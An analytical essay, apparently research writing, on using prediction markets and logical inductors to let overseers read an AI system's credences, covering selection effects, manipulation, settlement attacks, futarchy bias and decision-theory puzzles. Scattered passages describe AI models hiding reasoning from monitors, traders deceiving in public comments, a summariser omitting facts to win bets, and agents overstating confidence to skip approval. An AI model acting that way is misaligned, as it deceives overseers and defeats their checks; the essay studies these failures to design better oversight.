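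A high temperature also makes the price nearly useless. Suppose a market on a yes-or-no question needs 1,000 pieces of evidence, one trader has 100 of them, and the designer wants to limit that trader's influence to 0.01. The temperature must then be at least 10. Even if all 1,000 pieces support Yes, Yes wins the lottery with a probability of only 0.525, so no sensible trader would pay much more than that for a share. Hossain and colleagues accept that high temperatures blur the result, but point out that the organiser can still read the collected evidence and draw a conclusion directly.

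In this version too, a language model decides whether to admit each piece of evidence. Traders can challenge a decision by putting up money and writing a counterargument, but the same model decides again. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a central point of failure and expect the risk to shrink as models improve. They prove their results mathematically and don't test the market. They also assume that traders already have their evidence in a form they can submit. A trader who knows only relationships between unnamed variables would earn nothing for that knowledge unless the judging model could interpret it.

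## What happens when overseers train or select on the prices

Prices can mislead an overseer even if everyone involved wants them to be accurate. The problem gets worse if developers reject, retrain or penalise systems whose prices look alarming, because a price can then fall while the danger stays the same.

### Choosing the lowest reading

Suppose a developer builds 100 designs for a grid controller, and each has a credence of 0.2 that its schedules will black out a hospital within a year. The developer's readings of these credences scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, perhaps because the search for prices stops at slightly different values in each design. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 100 readings will average about 0.075. If the developer deploys the design with that reading, its actual credence is still 0.2, the same as that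 of the other 99.

The effect grows with the number of designs and shrinks if the developer averages many independent readings of each one.

| Designs compared | Lowest single reading | Lowest average of 25 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.168 |

Averaging reduces only random errors. If a design always prices sentences containing the word "hospital" too low, averaging 25 readings will not correct the error.

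A pass mark has a similar effect. If passing requires a reading below 0.1, a design with a credence of 0.2 will pass about 2.3 per cent of the time. A developer who keeps replacing failed designs with new ones that have the same credence will therefore get a pass after about 44 attempts on average, without having made anything safer.

Selection does find lower credences if the designs really differ. Suppose the credences themselves also vary around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 100 readings then averages about 0.02, and the credence of the design that produced it averages about 0.11, which is well below 0.2 but about five times the reading. A design may also have a low credence because it is bad at foreseeing outages, so selecting on even perfectly accurate readings would favour ignorant designs along with safe ones.

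### Paying traders for reassuring prices

Training can also change which traders hold the money in a market. Suppose two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth. Each day, the first gives an outage a probability of 0.3, which matches how often outages happen, and the second gives it 0.02. The price starts at their average, 0.16. Only one question in 20 ever settles, and the developer adds 5 per cent to the second bettor's money after every question because its bets keep the price low.

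After 200 questions, ten have settled, three of them with an outage. The first trader's accuracy has multiplied its wealth relative to the second's by about 320, but the bonuses have multiplied the second's relative wealth by about 17,000. The second trader now holds 98 per cent of the money, and the price is 0.025, compared with 0.30 if there were no bonuses.

If every question settled, the bonus would have to exceed 78 per cent per question to outweigh accuracy in the long run. If one in 20 settled, any bonus above 2.9 per cent would be enough. This could happen without the developer intending it, if overseers reward the whole system for passing review and the training algorithm credits the traders that pushed the price down.

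*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studied rich, biased traders in simulated election markets. Such a trader moved the price in proportion to its share of the money times the size of its bias. The distortion was usually temporary, but it lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the price. A trader that receives regular bonuses can sustain a distortion as long as the bonuses cover its losses.

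### Influencing whoever settles the bet

A trader can also make money by changing the event or verdict that decides the payout. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports evidence of this in a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over five minutes. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds before each settlement. Prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the orders were meant to move the price and did not reflect news.

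Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When late orders in these periods went against a side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. They used profits to identify 821 accounts that gained $8.2 million from manipulated periods in two months, but did not observe the traders' intentions directly.

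In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon made this the average over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

Settling bets by vote allows a different kind of manipulation. UMA weights each member's vote on disputed Polymarket bets by the number of tokens they hold. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, five accounts controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes and 13 controlled more than the 65 per cent needed to pass a result. UMA's rules reward voters for agreeing with the majority, so a voter who expects large holders to back a false answer has a reason to back it too. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites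 a March 2025 news report in which Polymarket described a large holder's attempt to hijack a result as an unprecedented attack.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet on a vote in which they both take part. The payout is the fraction of Yes votes. Alice trades first, from a price of 0.5. If she thinks Bob is likely to trade, and more likely to favour Yes than No, she moves the price to 0.8 under the logarithmic rule, the furthest she can go while leaving Bob enough profit to vote Yes too. They both vote Yes, Bob moves the price to 1, and with $b$ at 100 Alice gains 47 and Bob 22. Her price of 0.8 is set by how they divide the profit and is not an estimate of how likely Bob is to favour Yes.

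In an AI system, the trader with this opportunity might be a model that also writes the summaries a judge reads. It could bet that a schedule is safe, then leave the overloaded transformer out of its summary. The designer could copy Polymarket's remedy by averaging several judges' verdicts, but that helps only if the judges don't all read the same summary.

### Knowledge that moves elsewhere

Training down the price of one sentence can leave the information behind that price intact elsewhere in the system. Suppose a penalty pushes the price of "a hospital will lose power" down to 0.02. The market may still price "transformer 7 will exceed its rated load" at 0.4, and the scheduling component may use that price to plan around the outage or to hide its cause. A trader that links the two sentences could profit from the mismatch, but the penalty would discourage its bets because they push up the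 hospital price. If the overseer starts checking the transformer sentence and penalises its price too, the information may survive only in the prices of sentences about currents and temperatures, or inside a trader that never bets on it.

Researchers have found that language models penalised during training for suspicious reasoning can learn to hide it from a monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

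Even without such penalties, AI traders can keep much of what they know private. In the private-clue experiment described earlier, Galanis let the models write public comments and private notes to themselves. In 99 per cent of markets, the public comments were, on average, much shorter than the private notes and differed in content. Telling the models the results of earlier markets widened the gap in length and increased deception. An overseer who read only the prices and public comments would have missed much of the models' reasoning.

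### A distorted price pays whoever corrects it

Advocates of prediction markets argue, with good reason, that manipulators should expect to lose money and that other traders can profit by correcting the price. Under the logarithmic rule with $b$ at 100, a trader that moves a price from 0.5 to 0.9 buys about 220 shares for 161. If 0.5 was the right price, the shares are worth about 110 on average, so the trader expects to lose 51. Another trader can move the price back to 0.5 and expects to gain the same 51. If the manipulator then moves the price to 0.9 again, it expects to lose another 51.

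| Price moved from 0.5 to | Cost of the shares | Expected loss if 0.5 was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 51 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 161 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 391 | 161 |

The table also shows that the market is vulnerable to small distortions, because they cost almost nothing and correcting them earns just as little. A trader that has to spend 1 on computation to find a five-point error near 0.5 would lose money by correcting it.

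In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued that manipulators can improve prices. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. Those traders allow for the bias they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, which encourages traders to gather more information and can make prices more accurate on average.

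Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* clears up a common confusion about this result. A manipulator's purchase does raise the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. The result concerns the average over all the targets a manipulator might have, once other traders have responded to the possibility of manipulation. So even if the theory is right, an overseer may read a badly distorted price on a particular day. Hanson also says the theory is no absolute guarantee.

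### How well the defence works in practice

Early laboratory studies mostly supported Hanson and Oprea. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders tried to manipulate an asset's market price to mislead people who were using it to forecast the asset's value. The study found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, objected that manipulators in earlier experiments bore their own trading losses. They gave eight ordinary traders 300 units of money each and a clue that was right two thirds of the time. In most rounds, they added a manipulator who knew the truth, had 1,200 units, and earned money only when onlookers invested in the wrong answer.

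Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that all the clues together would justify. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Inexperienced onlookers did worse than chance, since their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth. The extra money in the market doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation was still 0.59 when Deck and colleagues gave the ordinary traders the same total amount. Each condition had only one session of 20 rounds, so the exact figures are uncertain.

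The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of their rounds, though they had no reason to seek one. They took part in 57 per cent of trades but placed only 22 per cent of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between buy and sell offers still gave some indication of the truth when the price did not.

Prices are also less useful if overseers merely suspect manipulation. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers voted on a policy after watching a market. Without manipulators, the highest price identified the right policy in more than 90 per cent of markets. With manipulators, it did so in 75 per cent when everyone knew they were present and 68 per cent when people knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of it. Each manager earned 400 for a correct policy, lost 400 for a wrong one and earned 100 for keeping the status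 quo, so following the market at 68 per cent accuracy would have earned 144 on average. The managers often ignored the market or voted against it, and when manipulators were present they earned less than the status quo would have paid. When managers suspected manipulators but there were none, they missed 37 per cent of the possible gain.

In real markets, large distortions have often disappeared quickly. *When Predictions Become News* describes a candidate's price that jumped from below 41 cents to nearly 49 and soon fell back. The economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets at racetracks, and their effect vanished within about 20 minutes.

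A much larger experiment found that small distortions can last for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets on the website Manifold into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone.

| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the gap reversed |
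|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, an amount worth $2 as a charitable donation. In markets with more traders than the median, 33 per cent of the gap disappeared in a week, compared with 17 per cent in the rest. The gap shrank by 47 per cent when the forecasting site Metaculus had an independent estimate for the same question and by 23 per cent when it did not, although that difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, prices also recovered only partly over six days.

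Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest that the price doesn't recover fully because traders treat it as evidence. A false price changes their beliefs, so they have less reason to correct it. If they go as far as adopting the price as their own credence, it doesn't recover at all. The tiny reward for correcting a five-point error probably matters too.

### When nobody can correct the price

A market can correct a wrong price only if at least one trader can detect the error and has enough money to bet against it. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* found in online experiments that people manipulated prices only when they were the sole trader, and stopped once a second trader made manipulation risky. Inside an AI system, a second trader trained on the same data may also miss the overloaded transformer, and a penalty on high outage prices discourages both traders from betting on an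 outage.

The corrector also needs the bet to settle. If only one bet in 20 settles and the rest are refunded, the expected gain from moving a price from 0.9 back to 0.5 falls from 51 to about 2.6. The manipulator's expected loss falls by the same amount, so a developer's bonus of 3 would make the distortion profitable.

An overseer who controls the traders' wealth can override the defence completely. A manipulator in a public market eventually runs out of money unless somebody outside keeps funding them, but a developer can fund manipulation indefinitely during training and remove the traders that bet against the preferred price. Deck and colleagues' manipulators, whose pay didn't depend on their trading results, are a closer model of this case than ordinary speculators.

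### Keeping the readings out of training

The most direct remedy is a rule that no reward, penalty or choice between designs may depend on how alarming a price is. The market could still reward traders for accuracy when bets are settled against the truth, and overseers could read the prices and refuse to deploy the system.

Under this rule, developers lose a training signal that is plentiful and easy to collect. A developer who wants the scheduler to avoid outages would have to use observed outages, simulations or engineers' reviews, which are slower and may miss rare failures. Prices can also still influence training through the reviews if engineers look up the outage price before they approve a schedule.

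A compromise is to train the scheduler on the prices but prevent that training from changing the market. This protects the traders' wealth and beliefs, but the scheduler will still learn to find schedules whose risks the market underestimates. The same problem arises when choosing the design with the lowest reading, but here there are thousands of schedules instead of 100 designs.

If overseers respond to an alarm, such as a price of 0.2, by scrapping the design and trying again until one passes, they are selecting designs by price, even if they never use the prices in training. They could instead require the developer to find the cause of the high price, fix it, and show by a physical test that the fix works. They could also record every failed attempt, so that a pass on the 44th isn't mistaken for a pass on the first. Both measures make an alarm more burdensome for the developer, so one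 under commercial pressure may prefer not to query the price at all.

A developer could reserve some sentences for audits. For example, it might train on the price of "a hospital will lose power" and leave out "a hospital's backup generator will start because the mains supply has failed". The second event can't happen without the first, so prices of 0.02 for the first and 0.25 for the second would expose a distortion. But if the developer then adjusts the system until the two prices are consistent, the reserved sentence has become part of the selection process, and the developer needs a new one for the next audit.

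## Choosing actions from conditional prices

Accurate prices offer little protection if the system chooses its actions without using them. The simplest way to connect the two is a fixed rule. For each available action, the policy looks up the price of every relevant outcome conditional on that action, multiplies it by the outcome's value, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. If $v(o)$ is the value of outcome $o$ and $P(o\mid a)$ is its price given action $a$, the total for that action is

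$$V(a)=\sum_o v(o)\,P(o\mid a).$$

Suppose a grid controller values a day without an outage at 1 and a day with one at 0. If the price of "no outage" is 0.97 given schedule A and 0.99 given schedule B, the controller runs schedule B, and an overseer can check the choice by comparing the two prices.

With a logical inductor, the policy has to exclude any schedule that no trader has considered. Such a schedule has a default conditional price of 1, so the controller would otherwise rank it above every schedule that traders have examined.

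Robin Hanson proposed a version for human organisations in 1999. The organisation opens a market for each option, takes the option with the best price, and cancels all bets in the other markets. Hanson called the use of this idea in government futarchy.

### When the choice carries information

Conditional prices can be correct forecasts and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose conditions on the grid are good on half of all days. Schedule A succeeds on 80 per cent of good days and 20 per cent of bad ones, while schedule B succeeds on 60 per cent of days whatever the conditions. Engineers can see the conditions and run A only on good days, so the price of success given A is 0.8.

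A controller that runs A every day because 0.8 is higher than 0.6 will succeed on only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of days. Running B every day would have succeeded on 0.6 of days, and the engineers' own practice succeeded on 0.7. Statisticians write P(success | A) for the probability of success on days when A happens to run, which is 0.8 here, and P(success | do(A)) for the probability if somebody makes A run regardless, which is 0.5.

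Hanson listed this objection to futarchy, which he called "decision selection bias", among the problems to discuss in the slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argued that the bias could lead a futarchy to make the wrong decision. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the dispute in 2025 with *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one of its examples, traders think that a new chief executive would slightly raise a company's share price, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair hates the current chief executive enough to damage the company. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour is true, so the share price conditional on a dismissal is low, even though the dismissal itself would help.

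In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that the bias arises only when the decision depends on information that arrives after traders set the price. An organisation can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing each decision shortly before making it. In the grid example, the bias disappears if the traders see the day's conditions and the controller uses only their prices. The price of success given A is then 0.8 on good days and 0.2 on bad ones. The controller runs A on good days and B on bad ones, and succeeds on 70 per cent of days, as the engineers did.

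Dynomight had argued that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it's heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, pays 1 per share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which way coin B lands before the close, its shares are worth almost 1. The shares pay 1 if the coin always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and coin B's shareholders get their money back.

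Bolton Bailey ran this market with real traders and revealed coin B's type a day before the close. Until then, the traders priced B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close the prices were right, as Hanson's account implies they would be.

Dynomight then suggested a version with an unpredictable close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's type, so either event is equally likely to come first. If $h$ is the probability that coin B lands heads and its price is higher than A's, a trader who buys a share of B at price $x$ expects to gain

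$$\tfrac12\,(h-x)+\tfrac12\,h\,(1-x),$$

which is zero at $x=2h/(1+h)$. With $h$ at 0.59, the price is 0.74. Even with $h$ at 0.45, it would be 0.62. If the market closed first, the organiser would then flip a coin with a 45 per cent chance of heads instead of one with a 60 per cent chance.

Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased and concludes that organisations should avoid this sequence. If the time of a decision is uncertain, they could open a new market just before each possible time, with "wait" as an extra option. A reader of Dynomight's post offered a different defence, arguing that a bad option's price stays inflated only while the option is unlikely to win, because traders sell once they might have to hold the shares to settlement. That helps when traders can see the decision coming, which they can't do if the market closes unpredictably. The price of 0.62 already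 reflects the chance that the organiser flips coin B at once.

A later critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can arise even if no outside information affects the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. Suppose traders believe the market would approve the statue only if the economy were strong. Approval then signals prosperity, which raises the price of welfare given approval. As a result, the market approves a statue that everyone knows is harmful. The belief sustains itself because traders who ignore it lose money.

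This argument is strongest while traders have private estimates of the economy that prices don't yet reflect. Once they can see the final prices, they know which option has won and learn nothing more from the approval. The price for rejecting the statue may still be wrong. Bets on rejection are refunded if the statue is approved, so when everyone expects approval, a trader who knows that rejection would be better can't profit from that knowledge without enough money to change the decision.

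There is little evidence from real organisations. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like proposed car features if market researchers tested them. Low and middling prices were far too optimistic, perhaps because traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. But Ford had not shown some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them, which could also explain why the prices were too high.

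An AI system can avoid much of this bias more easily than a company can. A logical inductor sets all of a day's prices together, and the policy can act on them immediately. But the policy must not use any information that the traders didn't have. For example, if a scheduling component checks a newer weather forecast before making the final choice, the bias returns.

### Bets that never settle

Once the controller runs B every day, nobody observes what A would have done. The price of success given A can then stay at 0.3 indefinitely, even if the right figure is 0.9, because the low price keeps the controller from choosing A and no bet settles that could correct it.

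*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends replacing cancelled bets with shares in combinations such as "A runs and succeeds", which settle whatever happens. Logical induction already computes conditional prices from such combinations, but they hardly help when the system almost never takes the action. Suppose "A runs" costs 0.001 and "A runs and succeeds" costs 0.0003, so the conditional price is 0.3. If the correct conditional price is 0.9, a share in "A runs and succeeds" is worth 0.0009, and a trader who knows this expects to gain only 0.0006 per share.

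Traders can also profit by steering the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently puts the probability of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

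| The expert reports | Solar | Wind | The company chooses | Expected payment to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| Dishonestly | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

The market pays experts only for improving the forecast for the option the company chooses. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

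Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first noticed this problem, proved in 2010 that if the decision maker chooses based on the forecasts without any randomness, no payment rule can make complete honesty the expert's uniquely best report in every case. If nobody will test an action, nobody can check the expert's forecast for it, so payment for accuracy gives the expert no reason to get it right. Dynomight proved a related result for markets that refund all bets when the final price is below a threshold. Two traders who disagree only about what lies below the threshold will pay the same for a share, whatever the payout formula.

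A similar conflict arises whenever a forecast is scored for accuracy and also decides something the forecaster cares about. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies AI agents whose stated confidence determines whether they may carry out a task without approval. Accuracy scoring rewards an agent for reporting its true confidence, but an agent that gains from doing the task has a reason to overstate it.

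### Testing actions at random

The remedy that Chen, Kash and colleagues propose is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide the payment by that chance. If the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $R(a)$ and the ordinary score for the forecast is $S$, the expert's expected payment for that action is

$$R(a)\times\frac{S}{R(a)}=S.$$

The expert can no longer gain by influencing the choice, because the expected payment is the same as if the company tested every action. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any of them. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't provide these incentives unless every action has a positive probability of being chosen. Wang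 and Pfeiffer (2021) showed in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that traders can make their forecasts by buying and selling shares. Their version gives the same expected payments, although the actual payments may be distributed differently.

Dividing by the probability also removes the correlation in the grid example. Suppose the controller runs A with probability 0.99 on good days and 0.01 on bad days.

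| Conditions | Chance that A runs | Success rate of A | Payout multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.2 | 100 |

Without the multiplier, the fair price of success given A is 0.794, because A runs almost entirely on good days. With the multiplier, each of the few bad days on which A runs counts 100 times, so the fair price is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the success rate of always running A.

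*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that no payout structure can reward traders for causal knowledge while letting decision makers act on it. The paper only considers settling markets on randomly chosen decisions without multiplying the payouts to make up for how rarely bets settle, and that approach does have serious weaknesses. In its example, a market settles on a random 1 per cent of decisions, and officials follow the higher price in 80 per cent of the rest. A contractor that bids up its own price would lose its bets only 0.5 per cent of the time but win the contract 79 per cent of the time. It could risk nearly 160 times the contract's value and still break even on average. Multiplying payouts by 200 would make the expected loss as large as if every bet settled, but the contractor would need enough money to cover the multiplied losses.

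That need for reserves also limits the remedy inside an AI system. If the multiplier is 100, a trader that can lose at most 1 must cut its orders to about a hundredth of their usual size, so it gains or loses influence much more slowly. More actions make this worse. With ten schedules and 1 per cent exploration shared equally among the nine that look worse, each of the nine has a probability of about 0.0011 and a multiplier of 900. Under the logarithmic rule with $b$ at 100, the market maker's largest possible loss on a yes-or-no question then rises from 69 to about 62,000.

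The direct harm from exploration depends on how bad the alternatives are. If B succeeds on 60 per cent of days and A on 50 per cent, running A on a random 1 per cent of days lowers the success rate only from 0.6 to 0.599. But if A would black out a hospital, the controller would cause three or four blackouts a year. At that rate, it would also take more than 27 years to observe A 100 times.

A designer could exclude dangerous schedules from the random tests, but then traders would have no reason to forecast the effects of those schedules accurately, and an overseer needs those forecasts most. If simulations settled the bets instead, the price would be a forecast of the simulator's output.

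### Asking for a recommendation instead

An organisation that can't run random tests can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one action and forecasts only that action's result. The decision maker always follows the recommendation, so the forecast can be checked against what happens.

Paying the expert for an accurate forecast creates a new problem, because some actions have more predictable results than others. If a good schedule has an uncertain result and a bad one is certain to cause an outage, an expert paid for accuracy will recommend the bad one.

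Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payment must instead work like selling the expert shares in the project. For example, each share might pay 1 if the schedule succeeds, with a price that rises steadily from 0 for the first share to 1 for the hundredth. An expert who believes that the schedule has a 0.6 chance of success buys 60 shares for 18 and expects them to pay 36, a gain of 18. If the expert recommended a schedule with a 0.5 chance, the expected gain would be only 12.5. The expert therefore recommends the best schedule, and the number of shares bought reveals its chance of success.

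This method can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but nothing else. If the decision maker cares about total costs, an overseer would learn the expected cost but not the probability that a hospital loses power. The rules also forbid experts from profiting from failure, so nobody can bet against the project. A further drawback for an AI system is that a predictor holding shares in an outcome benefits if it happens, unlike a predictor rewarded only for accuracy on events it can't affect.

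Competition between predictors may preserve more information. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more predictors by how much better each does than the others, so that their scores sum to zero. The decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action whose forecast is best. If one predictor understates how good an action is to keep it from being chosen, a rival's honest forecast can still get it chosen. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards an easily predicted action, because its rivals can predict it just as well. The paper proves that the decision maker takes the best action in any equilibrium, without having to test actions at random. However, two copies of one model may make the same mistake about an action that neither has seen tried.

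### An agent that reasons about its own choice

An AI system's policy is a program, so traders may be able to work out what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It takes whichever has the higher expected value according to the conditional prices. Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a logical inductor that makes the agent take the $5 every time.

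In this market, one trader starts with most of the money. The trader bets that the agent will gain 5 if it takes the $5 and, say, 0 if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The bets about the $5 prove accurate, and those about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day, while the other traders are too poor to change the prices.

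One reply points out that the problem disappears if the market gives every proved sentence a price of 1 and keeps its prices logically consistent, because the axioms prove that taking $10 yields $10. But the example is a simple stand-in for decisions whose results nobody can prove in advance, such as changing a power network's schedule. Another reader suggested adding traders that keep the probability of every action above a minimum. This wouldn't make the rich trader lose money, because its bets are void unless the agent takes the $10.

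The agent can force such bets to settle by taking each action on a small, pseudorandom fraction of days. The rich trader then loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all other days. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose a hospital starts its backup generator whenever it expects schedule A. If the controller runs A only as a random test, the hospital is never ready, and A looks more dangerous than it would be if chosen regularly. Garrabrant gives a similar example in which the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the $5. Random tests don't change the prediction, so the agent learns to take the $10 and misses the reward.

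Logical reasoning about the policy can also produce a wrong answer that no amount of good experience prevents. *Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, explains the problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay where it is and get 0. A troll will blow up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, in which case the agent loses 10.

One version has an agent that normally takes the action with the higher expected value. If it ever gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses anyway. Researchers call this the chicken rule, and it prevents the agent from rejecting an action merely because it has proved that it won't take it. The troll counts the chicken rule as a bad reason. Crossing for the expected gain would be perfectly safe, yet the agent can reason as follows:

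1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent believes whatever it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It can't have crossed for the expected gain, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.

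Löb's theorem states that if a system of axioms proves that a given sentence is true if it has a proof, the system also proves the sentence. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. It would refuse even if its loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit.

The agent never crosses the bridge, so the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" is trivially true. A price near 1 is therefore an accurate credence in that sentence, but it is a very poor guide to whether the agent should cross.

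Demski also considers an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores at random, with a troll that punishes random crossings. The agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then stop once the market's prices reflect the argument against crossing. An overseer could watch thousands of good decisions and get no warning of this. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 post, tentatively reaches the similar conclusion that an agent probably ends up refusing to cross if its inductor's prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, and that the original inductor algorithm appears to have a loophole that allows the same failure.

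Some readers found the agent's reasoning sensible because they thought an agent that crosses despite a proof of disaster must have something wrong with it. Demski disagrees, and compares the agent to a chess player who thinks "I would only make this move if I had gone mad, so my later moves would be terrible" and so avoids good moves for no reason. The player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it would be mad. Demski doesn't expect trolls to be a common practical danger and uses the example mainly to test theories of how an agent should evaluate actions it won't take.

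Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) discusses two kinds of repair. The first loosens the connection between proofs and prices, so that a proof doesn't immediately make the agent certain. This may block the argument, but it weakens the coherence that makes the prices useful to an overseer. The second keeps estimates of what an action would cause separate from the conditional prices, so the agent could be sure that it won't cross while still estimating that crossing would be safe. However, the overseer would have to inspect those estimates too, and no bet can settle an estimate about an action the agent never takes.

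### What a hard-wired policy guarantees

If a short, fixed program chooses the action with the highest value of $V(a)$, an overseer can verify that every choice follows from the displayed prices and work out how far a price would have to move to change it. For example, a program that chooses B at 0.99 over an alternative at 0.97 would switch if the price for B fell by more than 0.02. Using such a program also removes the original worry about fidelity, that a separate neural network could override the market.

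The guarantee covers only outcomes that have a value in the formula. If the designer counted repair costs but forgot hospitals, the overseer might read a price of 0.3 for "a hospital will lose power" and the controller might still run the schedule. A rule that blocks any schedule for which this price is above 0.01 would fix this case, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write it. The guarantee also covers only the schedules on the list. If a neural network proposes them, what it has learned and any errors it makes affect the outcome without appearing in any price.

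Hard-wiring the policy also reduces performance somewhat. The policy can use only what traders have expressed as prices on the listed outcomes, whereas a trained policy can use whatever its network has learned. A hard-wired policy must also ignore information that arrives after trading, and it needs random tests to keep the prices of rejected actions accurate. Auction-based agents need no separate policy because they sell traders the right to act.

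An overseer's veto can bring back the correlation problem even when the policy is hard-wired. Suppose a fifth of proposed schedules contain a serious flaw. A flawed schedule causes an outage with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.01, and overseers catch and reject 90 per cent of the flawed ones. The price of an outage, given that a schedule goes ahead, is then about 0.03, because overseers reject most flawed schedules. An overseer who takes 0.03 as a reason to skip the review faces a risk of about 0.19. The overseer could instead ask for the price of an outage given that the schedule goes ahead without a review, but bets on that question never settle if overseers review every schedule.

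## Systems in which the traders themselves act

In some market designs, traders bid for control of the system instead of betting on sentences, and the highest bidder chooses the next action. The auction therefore determines what the system does, with no separate component that could override it. But a bid for the right to act may reveal little about what the trader believes.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

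In Holland's bucket brigade, each rule that won the right to post its message paid its bid to the rules that had been active one step earlier. A rule could therefore earn money by helping to set up a later success, even if it never received a reward directly.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, describes how later designs fixed problems in Holland's economy. In Holland's version, money could be created from nothing and cause inflation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs of the late 1980s conserved money. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, added strict property rights. One trader at a time owns the right to act and collect rewards, and it sells that right to the highest bidder.

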